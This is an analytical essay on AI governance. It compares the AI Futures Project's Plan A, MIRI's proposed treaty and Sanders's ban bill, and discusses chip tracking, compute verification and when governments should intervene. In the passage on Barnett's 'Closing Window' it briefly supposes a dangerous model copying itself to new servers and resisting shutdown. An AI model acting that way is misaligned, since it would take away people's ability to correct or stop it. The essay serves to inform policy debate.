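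The ceiling on AI ability matters just as much, because without it publication would give every competitor the latest methods and show them how close they were to the leader. The race models suggest that this can make a close race more dangerous. Plan A can offer far more transparency than any existing law only because it also intervenes much more in AI development.

### Proposals to halt development

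*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents MIRI's proposed treaty. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

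Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000. If each chip did 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks, but would need four years to reach 10^24. The limit on chips therefore supports the limit on training well, as long as 10^24 operations are too few to train something dangerous.

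The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls to a third every year. After five years, a training run of 10^24 operations could match one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. A single invention can also bring sudden progress. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was worth about two years of ordinary improvement. MIRI's proposal would therefore make it illegal to work on more capable general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills.

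Two of the treaty's authors, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, had compared four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025):

- In "Light-Touch", governments mostly leave companies alone, so there is no limit to verify, enforce or lift.
- In "US National Project", the United States races to superintelligence and then uses its power to limit everyone else. No other country has to agree to the limits or to when they end.
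- In "Threat of Sabotage", rivals watch one another through spies and attack projects that go too far. The limit is whatever each will tolerate, and it lasts as long as the threat does.
- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous development, and later use them together.

Barnett and Scher consider only the last of these acceptable, and the treaty shows what the halt might look like.

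Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, according to its official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and begun reviewing models.

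The definition of superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that this describes models already on sale, and the summary gives no computing limit that would settle whether it does. Because the agency's duties include supervising the destruction of superintelligence, it might then have to supervise the destruction of those models. The second part of the definition, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, describes the danger more directly but is much harder to test.

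| | Plan A | MIRI's treaty | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | A ceiling on ability that both countries raise together | No new training above 10^24 operations, and no research towards superintelligence | No superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced AI |
| Verification | Mutual inspection and published research | Chip tracking, site monitoring, intelligence and interviews | A federal agency monitors frontier models |
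| Enforcement | Each country regulates its companies, and a rival can destroy new data centres if the deal fails | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |
| Exit | When the evidence shows that superintelligence would be safe, perhaps in 2040 | When alignment methods have a record of success over years, which may take decades | None for the ban, and new federal rules for the pause |

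MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about which failure is more likely. MIRI fears that governments would restart AI development before anyone had solved alignment, while the AI Futures Project fears that a long halt would collapse before alignment was solved. They also differ on how much risk to accept. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and would presumably reject a plan that Kokotajlo thinks has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe.

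### Finding chips and checking their use

All these agreements depend on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors could start by using manufacturers' sales records, electricity use and intelligence reports to find them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits, but this technology is less ready for use.

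Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. Smuggling makes this harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Official sales records won't show where those chips went, though most of them probably still need large buildings and a lot of electricity.

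Epoch's estimate implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents, so even a remainder of 1.5% would be 30,000. At the speed assumed above, those chips could exceed MIRI's limit in less than a day and reach California's threshold in 11 weeks. Plan A handles this better than a halt does, because a hidden project would have to overtake legal projects that had far more chips and were still improving, whereas under a halt it would have no legal competitor.

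Inspectors also need to know whether a site is only running approved models or training new ones, which they can't see from outside. One way to tell the difference is to record the traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Devices on every data cable compute a short code, or hash, from each message that enters or leaves the site.
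2. The operator stores the messages. If it altered one later, the message would no longer match its hash.
3. An auditor picks some messages at random, and the operator sends them to a secure facility that protects their contents.
4. The facility checks them. It could, for example, run the approved model again on the same input and compare the answers.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on random samples, which keep the cost low. If 1% of the records were false, an auditor who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

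A simpler method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model across many chips usually requires much more communication than running one. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from running models. Inspectors would not have to read any customer's messages.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars. But the technology is still at an early stage. In an early test, engineers apparently needed about 24 hours to erase one rack of equipment and left more than 100 terabytes of memory uncleared, which someone could use to hide work from the auditors.

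Some activities would escape all these checks. A researcher can invent a better algorithm on paper. A company could use an approved model to do AI research while appearing to serve an ordinary customer. Plan A would allow AI to do AI research only in the monitored research centres, and would allow completely private use only of models behind the frontier. Inspectors would still have to recognise AI research when a customer split it into small requests.

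### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to open in September 2026 could be useful before any treaty. If American AI agents hacked a Chinese hospital during a test, for example, officials could quickly explain that it was an accident, not an attack. The two countries also agreed that month to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, but neither the channel nor the dialogue commits them to limit development or admit inspectors.

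MIRI proposes to reach its treaty in stages, starting with measures to increase trust and transparency, and the September agreement could be the first stage. But the usual pace of arms control would be far too slow. START, which cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. At that rate, talks that began in September 2026 would produce a treaty in 2035.

Kokotajlo would rather follow the example of American and Soviet officials in the Second World War, who worked together constantly even while the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of people in each government in regular contact, solving problems as they arise. The two wartime governments had a common enemy, though, and the American and Chinese governments would first have to see uncontrolled AI as one.

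### Would better algorithms defeat the deal?

One reader of *AI 2040* objected online that limits on data centres are not enough, because researchers may discover a method that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. He wanted governments to treat new methods like nuclear secrets and punish researchers who share them. The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A would also slow progress in algorithms, and that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It was open to a stricter version if there were enough political will.

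A simple calculation supports the critic unless the slowdown works. If methods kept improving threefold a year for ten years, a training run that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^21, which sixteen H100s could finish in two and a half days. Inspectors could not find every set of 16 chips, so Plan A has to slow algorithmic progress sharply or solve alignment before training takes so little compute.

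Publishing new methods makes this problem worse, since secret projects could use all of them. AI 2040 argues that the methods couldn't be kept secret anyway, because researchers can memorise many of them and governments are good at spying. It prefers limiting the number of new methods to guarding them better, and it treats badly made rules as a greater worry than secret projects. That is reasonable for methods that need a large data centre, but much less reassuring for one that doesn't, because nobody could withdraw it after publication. The plan could reduce this risk by letting inspectors hold back such a discovery, but then the public would have to trust the inspectors.

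### Would either country cheat?

In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of winning, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader replied that China could gain even if its project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. Alexander accepts part of this argument, and thinks China would sign partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would be giving up a lead, so to sign, it would need to believe that winning the race was dangerous for the winner.

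Kokotajlo thinks a country's AI might turn on it, which its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do, and that a president could use superintelligence against domestic opponents. If both governments accepted this, each would have a selfish reason to hold back, as in the trust dilemma discussed earlier. If only one accepted it, the other would have more reason to cheat.

American commitment to the agreement may be harder to secure than *AI 2040* assumes. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property claims. A president alone can't commit the country for a decade, and the next president might withdraw.

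Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should limit its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both are right, a domestic limit would give the president perhaps six months or a little more to reach a deal.

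Even willing partners might disagree about when to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises the plan's openness but criticizes it for having no procedure for making decisions. If American experts judged a model safe and Chinese experts did not, each government might suspect the other of seeking an advantage. MIRI's treaty would give such decisions to an executive council, but the council could deadlock because its only initial members would be the United States and China.

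An agreement could also concentrate power inside each country. Several readers called Plan A's chip tracking "Orwellian", according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. That seems exaggerated, because ordinary people don't own these chips in large numbers. MIRI's plan to monitor researchers is more intrusive, and a government could use it to harass scientists it disliked. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. Friedman is concerned that AI could strengthen the Communist Party's hold on China even if no country dominated the world.

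### Could enforcement start a war?

Plan A's kill switches and foreign data centres are meant to let a country punish cheating without killing anyone. They would work best in the first years. By the late 2030s, AI on those computers would do most of the work in both economies, so destroying them could cut off food, medicine and electricity. A government might then hesitate to act against a real violation. It might also threaten to use the kill switches in an unrelated dispute, for instance over Taiwan, and hackers might try to take control of the switches.

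MIRI's treaty creates a different danger because it would also apply to countries that never sign. Article I of the full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), commits members to helping with reasonable measures to stop development elsewhere, or at least not impeding them. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty survived when India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, but MIRI doesn't think the world could survive one such failure with superintelligence.

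Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and the draft includes a process for settling disputes before stronger action. But 30,000 hidden chips could exceed the training limit in a day, so members might have to decide quickly, and on weak evidence, whether to attack a nuclear-armed country. Scher and colleagues accept such risks because they expect an uncontrolled race to be worse. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely would have good reason to reject them. The disagreement is smaller if inspectors already have access to a site, because they can check a suspicion before anyone considers bombing it.

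## Keeping the ability to intervene later

A treaty with China, a national project or a ban on superintelligence would be hard to enact, and would have serious downsides if the danger turned out to be small. Some researchers therefore want governments to prepare to intervene without intervening yet. Officials would collect information, hire experts and build the tools they might need, then decide whether to intervene once they knew more. This works only if officials can still act by then, and they could lose that ability in several ways.

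### Buying information and capacity

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest case for this approach. It starts from four assumptions. Within ten years, AI might change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or what risks it will bring. Governments will have to oversee any technology with so much military importance. Building institutions that can do this well will take years.

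If Winter and Bullock are right, detailed rules written now will probably be wrong, but a government that waits for certainty before hiring anyone will be too late. Their example of an early rule is California's SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. California would have needed a new statute to change the threshold, so Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers.

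The proposal is "radical" in how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They argue that even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money, a 5% chance of improving the transition to such powerful AI would justify the cost a thousand times over. As an invented example, suppose a $100 million programme has a 5% chance of preventing 1% of a $10 trillion loss. Its expected benefit would be $5 billion, or 50 times its cost. The argument is strong for measures whose only downside is the money spent, but much weaker for measures that could also do serious harm, so Winter and Bullock limit themselves to policies that they think would hardly slow innovation.

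Winter and Bullock would make companies publish whatever is safe to reveal and send sensitive details to a federal agency, because most states can't store or use them securely. A rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department roughly one email every few months. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock would later add audits, and they want a federal law that protects employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. Congress should not override state AI laws until it has a federal standard to replace them. It passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a period with neither could last for years.

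They consider hiring the most important step. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as CAISI, its American counterpart, and they think even the British institute's funding is far too low. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and stationing some of its staff inside AI companies.

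Winter and Bullock choose not to recommend broader emergency powers. They acknowledge that a runaway model or an AI-designed pathogen would require the executive to act quickly, but they saw in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic how officials can turn such powers against a domestic company. Their plan could therefore leave a well-informed agency that discovers a dangerous model without a suitable legal power to stop it.

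### How the option to intervene could disappear

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. Barnett's test is whether they could enforce the kind of halt proposed by his employer, MIRI, which would limit training, keep chips in monitored data centres and restrict research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, he and his co-authors judged that these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, but would work less well as AI advanced.

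The first danger is that chips spread too widely for governments to find. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and smuggled chips don't appear in public records. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, says investigators and others have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. Losing track of enough chips for one large training run would be a problem even if governments could still find most of the others.

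Better algorithms reduce the number of chips such a run requires. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, 16 chips could train an equally capable one in the same time after about eight years at the slow rate, or a little over two years at the fast rate. Researchers are also learning to split one training run across many small sites, each of which might escape inspection.

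Once someone has trained a dangerous model, control becomes much harder. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and developers make many copies during ordinary training, so no government could prove to another that it had deleted them all. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help build a catastrophic successor, even if it could not cause a catastrophe itself. A government that waited to see such a model before intervening would therefore act too late. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, even extreme measures such as disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse might fail.

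Barnett also rates how easily governments could undo each change:

| Event | Why it makes restraint harder | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips spread beyond tracking | Secret projects have enough computing power | With difficulty |
| Algorithms become more efficient | Smaller sites can train dangerous models | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Nobody can verify that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
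| Someone releases a dangerous model | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Restrictions cost more and lose public support | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain political influence | They lobby against restrictions | Yes |
| States refuse inspections | Neither side can trust the other to comply | Yes |

Officials may not notice when they pass the point after which they can no longer intervene. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Tests can miss important abilities even after training. A company could disclose everything it knew and still give no warning, because it might not know that its latest model could build a dangerous successor. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they have clear warning.

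But Barnett's standard is demanding. A government that wanted to delay a few American companies for a year could tolerate far more missing chips than one that wanted a worldwide halt lasting decades. He accepts that his measures matter less to governments that would accept less assurance. His ratings are also judgments rather than measurements, and some of the losses he describes may be decades away.

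He does not call for a halt now. He recommends measures that he thinks would be fairly cheap today:

- Find existing stockpiles of chips, act against smuggling, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work. Encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.
- Restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, so that only a few factories can make advanced chips.
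- Pay for technology that can tell whether chips are training a model or running one, and that can withstand tampering by a state.
- Make companies report their models' abilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, perhaps with resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.
- Begin exchanging information with China, including the locations of major data centres.

Winter and Bullock agree with Barnett about reporting and about protecting model weights from theft, but they don't propose tracking chips. A government that followed only their advice could be well informed but unable to intervene. Barnett's plan has greater drawbacks, since chipmakers would lose sales and small companies would have less choice about where to run their models.

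Congress may soon adopt part of it. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, the AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to verify the location of exported chips. Congress still has to pass the package.

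An American semiconductor trade group had called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company, a member of the group, could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

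The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's wording supports this point. Unless inspectors came at random or at very short notice, incriminating items could be moved off the site before they arrived. The requirement would also apply only to chips abroad, while most of the computing power is in the United States.

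### A committee, experts, a registry and convertible data centres

Marsh offers a more specific programme in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post he wrote for the AI Futures Project before the group published *AI 2040*. He looked for steps that would help whether the United States ended up racing China or making a deal with it, and found few.

Marsh would first create a joint select committee of the House and Senate, limited to two years, to investigate whether an intelligence explosion is likely and how the country should prepare. Members could call company leaders to hearings, subpoena confidential information and hire their own specialists. He prefers Congress for this because its members hold many different views and don't all leave when a president does. Existing committees have too much other work. The time limit would also make the new committee less likely to start promoting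 the industry, as the congressional committee on atomic energy did.

Marsh would then bring technical staff into the executive branch, mainly the White House, CAISI and the Commerce bureau that handles export controls. The government could borrow people from universities and nonprofits, appoint consultants directly, or use a provision of the Defense Production Act to set up a reserve of AI experts. He would put the best experts in small teams with a broad mandate, because people used to autonomy won't want to work under managers who know little about AI. Low salaries and demands for political loyalty could also drive them away.

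Marsh's third proposal is a chip registry, a database of the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain speed. American intelligence agencies could begin tracing foreign chips without anyone's permission, since large data centres are hard to hide. For chips in the United States, he thinks section 705 of the Defense Production Act would probably let the government demand the information. As a partial precedent, President Obama used the act in 2011 to make telecommunications companies disclose foreign-made parts in their networks, according to Reason's *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning*. The United States could later compare its registry with a Chinese one.

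Finally, Marsh wants a way to convert data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Without it, the only sure way to stop training might be to unplug the chips, and AI companies would fight hard against losing most of their revenue. He would proceed in stages:

1. The government pays for the development of equipment that lets chips run only models on an approved list.
2. Engineers test it in small American data centres.
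3. New data centres must be built so that workers can install the equipment quickly.
4. An agency trains a few thousand installers and auditors.
5. If the United States and China reach a deal, the agency converts a large share of the country's chips.

The technology for verifying how AI chips are used is far from ready. Fist and colleagues write that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on it. They propose a pilot data centre and a contest. Teams in the contest would sign mock agreements about their own small clusters of chips, and could then win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others who cheat.

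Marsh admits that giving the executive branch more expertise could backfire, because skilled staff might help it issue bad regulations or take sole control of the AI industry. He considers this a minor drawback because he thinks the United States is fairly resistant to coups and that much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret. Resistance to coups is less reassuring if AI could replace the soldiers and officials who would otherwise refuse to take part.

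He is more doubtful about policies that would strengthen the United States against China. Export controls on chips could slow Chinese developers, but they also encourage smuggling and push China to make its own chips, which would make a later deal harder to verify. Better security would prevent theft of models, but it might also hide an intelligence explosion. He has similar doubts about preparing to sabotage Chinese data centres and about a Manhattan Project for AI.

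### When waiting is the better choice

A simple example with invented numbers shows when a government should intervene now and when it should require disclosure and wait. A catastrophe costs 100 units. Intervention costs 10, in lost benefits from AI and greater government power, whether it happens now or later. The assumed probabilities are:

- a 15% chance that the danger is real, in which case a catastrophe follows unless the government intervenes;
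- a 70% chance that disclosure reveals a real danger in time;
- an 80% chance that the government can still intervene successfully at that point.

Intervening now costs 10 for certain and, in this example, always prevents the catastrophe. If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the danger is real. If the danger is real, there is a 56% chance (0.7 × 0.8) that the government both notices it and can still act. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

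0.15 × (0.56 × 10 + 0.44 × 100) = 7.4.

Waiting is better. The choice changes when the chance that the danger is real passes about 20%, because 0.20 × 49.6 is roughly 10. That threshold falls as later intervention becomes less likely to be possible:

| Chance that the government can still intervene later | Expected cost of waiting if the chance of danger is 15% | Chance of danger above which it should act now |
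|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.4 | 20% |
| 60% | 9.3 | 16% |
| 40% | 11.2 | 13% |
| 20% | 13.1 | 11% |

With a 15% chance of danger, the government should wait only if it has at least a 53% chance of being able to intervene later. Suppose that chance is 40% today, but a chip registry and the other preparations would raise it to 80%. The government should then intervene now, at a cost of 10 units, unless it makes these preparations, which would let it wait at an expected cost of 7.4 units. The preparations are therefore worth up to 2.6 units, about a quarter of the cost of intervening now.

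Better disclosure is also worth more to a government that is more likely to be able to act on it. Raising the chance of a timely warning from 70% to 90% saves 2.2 units if the government has an 80% chance of being able to intervene, but 1.1 if it has a 40% chance. This supports combining Winter and Bullock's reporting duties with Barnett's controls on chips.

Barnett's invisible point of no return is not automatically a reason to intervene early. If officials think the chance of being able to act later is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, they can use the average, 50%. The expected loss from waiting is then 10.3, only slightly more than from acting. But officials can't plan to wait until just before they lose the ability to act, because they won't know when that will happen.

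The result also depends on how much harm intervention does and how likely it is to succeed. If intervention did 30 units of harm, perhaps because it might lead to a dictatorship, waiting would be better as long as the chance of danger was below 49%. If intervening now had only an 80% chance of preventing the catastrophe, for instance because a foreign company might continue development, the threshold in the original example would rise from 20% to 34%. A real government can also reconsider every few months, so it mainly needs to know how much harder intervention will become before its next review.

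### Could disclosure replace action?

Legislators who pass a disclosure law can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and companies have reason to support the law if it makes stricter ones less likely. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026) presented the essay as "a third way" between regulating and not regulating. Because he co-founded Anthropic, critics could suspect that the approach favors the industry. Once a disclosure law is in place, the state might keep collecting reports without intervening because each new danger seems too uncertain to act on.

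Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules can support these measures and keep campaigning for more. They wrote in April that neither a treaty against frontier development nor a moratorium on data centres had a realistic chance of becoming law soon. The debate has continued in California since the state required disclosure, and officials recommended stronger powers about a year after SB 53 became law. But the attack on Hugging Face may have influenced that recommendation more than anything companies disclosed under the act.

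A stronger safeguard is to decide in advance what evidence will lead to action. Winter and Bullock mention "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to set risk thresholds for AI that automates AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would consider how to move the company's researchers and computers towards safety work and wider use of existing AI. Because the government would only have to consider this, it could still easily delay acting.

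A law could instead require approval for extensive internal use of new models once AI had doubled the pace of a company's research. METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard this would be to apply. Its best estimate was about double, but its plausible range began well below that, so Anthropic could reasonably deny that it had reached the threshold. The law would have to specify who makes the estimate and what happens if the evidence is unclear. Congress could require approval whenever the evaluator's best estimate reached the threshold, and let the company challenge that estimate afterwards. Otherwise a company could use the uncertainty to continue without approval, which is the situation Barnett fears.

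### Would officials misuse these powers sooner?

The Defense Production Act shows how far emergency powers can drift from their original purpose. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminium and copper, as Lawfare describes. In 2000 President Clinton used it to keep natural gas flowing to a bankrupt California utility. In March 2026 the Energy Department used it to order an oil company to restart a California pipeline that state regulators had kept shut after a 2015 spill, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (2026). If Congress created a power to stop superintelligence, the government could likewise use it to punish a company or favour its rival.

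Winter and Bullock answer that reports, evaluations and whistleblower protections are hard to abuse, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. They also suggest banning officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. But White House supervision doesn't help if the president is the one misusing the power. A reader of Bullock (2026) pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled in June that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Congress may therefore struggle to create an AI regulator that the president can't control. This makes Marsh's committee more valuable, because the president can't dismiss its members.

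Two of Marsh's other proposals, a chip registry and a list of approved models, carry more risk than he admits. The danger is what the government could do to AI companies. A president could use the registry to find the computers for a national project, and whoever controlled the list could shut out a company by leaving its models off. The registry would not involve much surveillance of ordinary people. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander notes that the Trump administration had already adopted rules in January 2026 that make chipmakers check their customers' identity and security, as part of its policy on selling certain chips to China.

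Keeping the government ignorant would not prevent abuse either. Officials acted against Anthropic twice in 2026 and showed little sign of technical expertise. Better-informed officials might have asked for a narrower remedy, though expertise would not stop an official who wanted to punish a company. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that regulatory capacity can be abused but is probably essential to any system that can keep up with AI.

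Refusing to create a new emergency power has a similar limit, because officials can stretch an old one, as they did with export controls in June. Congress could instead pass a narrow power that expires unless renewed, requires published reasons and early court review, and replaces the broader powers in such cases. It could also bar the government from using the registry to take over chips, or the list of approved models to block a company, without a separate vote. A determined president might still ignore these limits, but companies and courts would have a clear rule to enforce.
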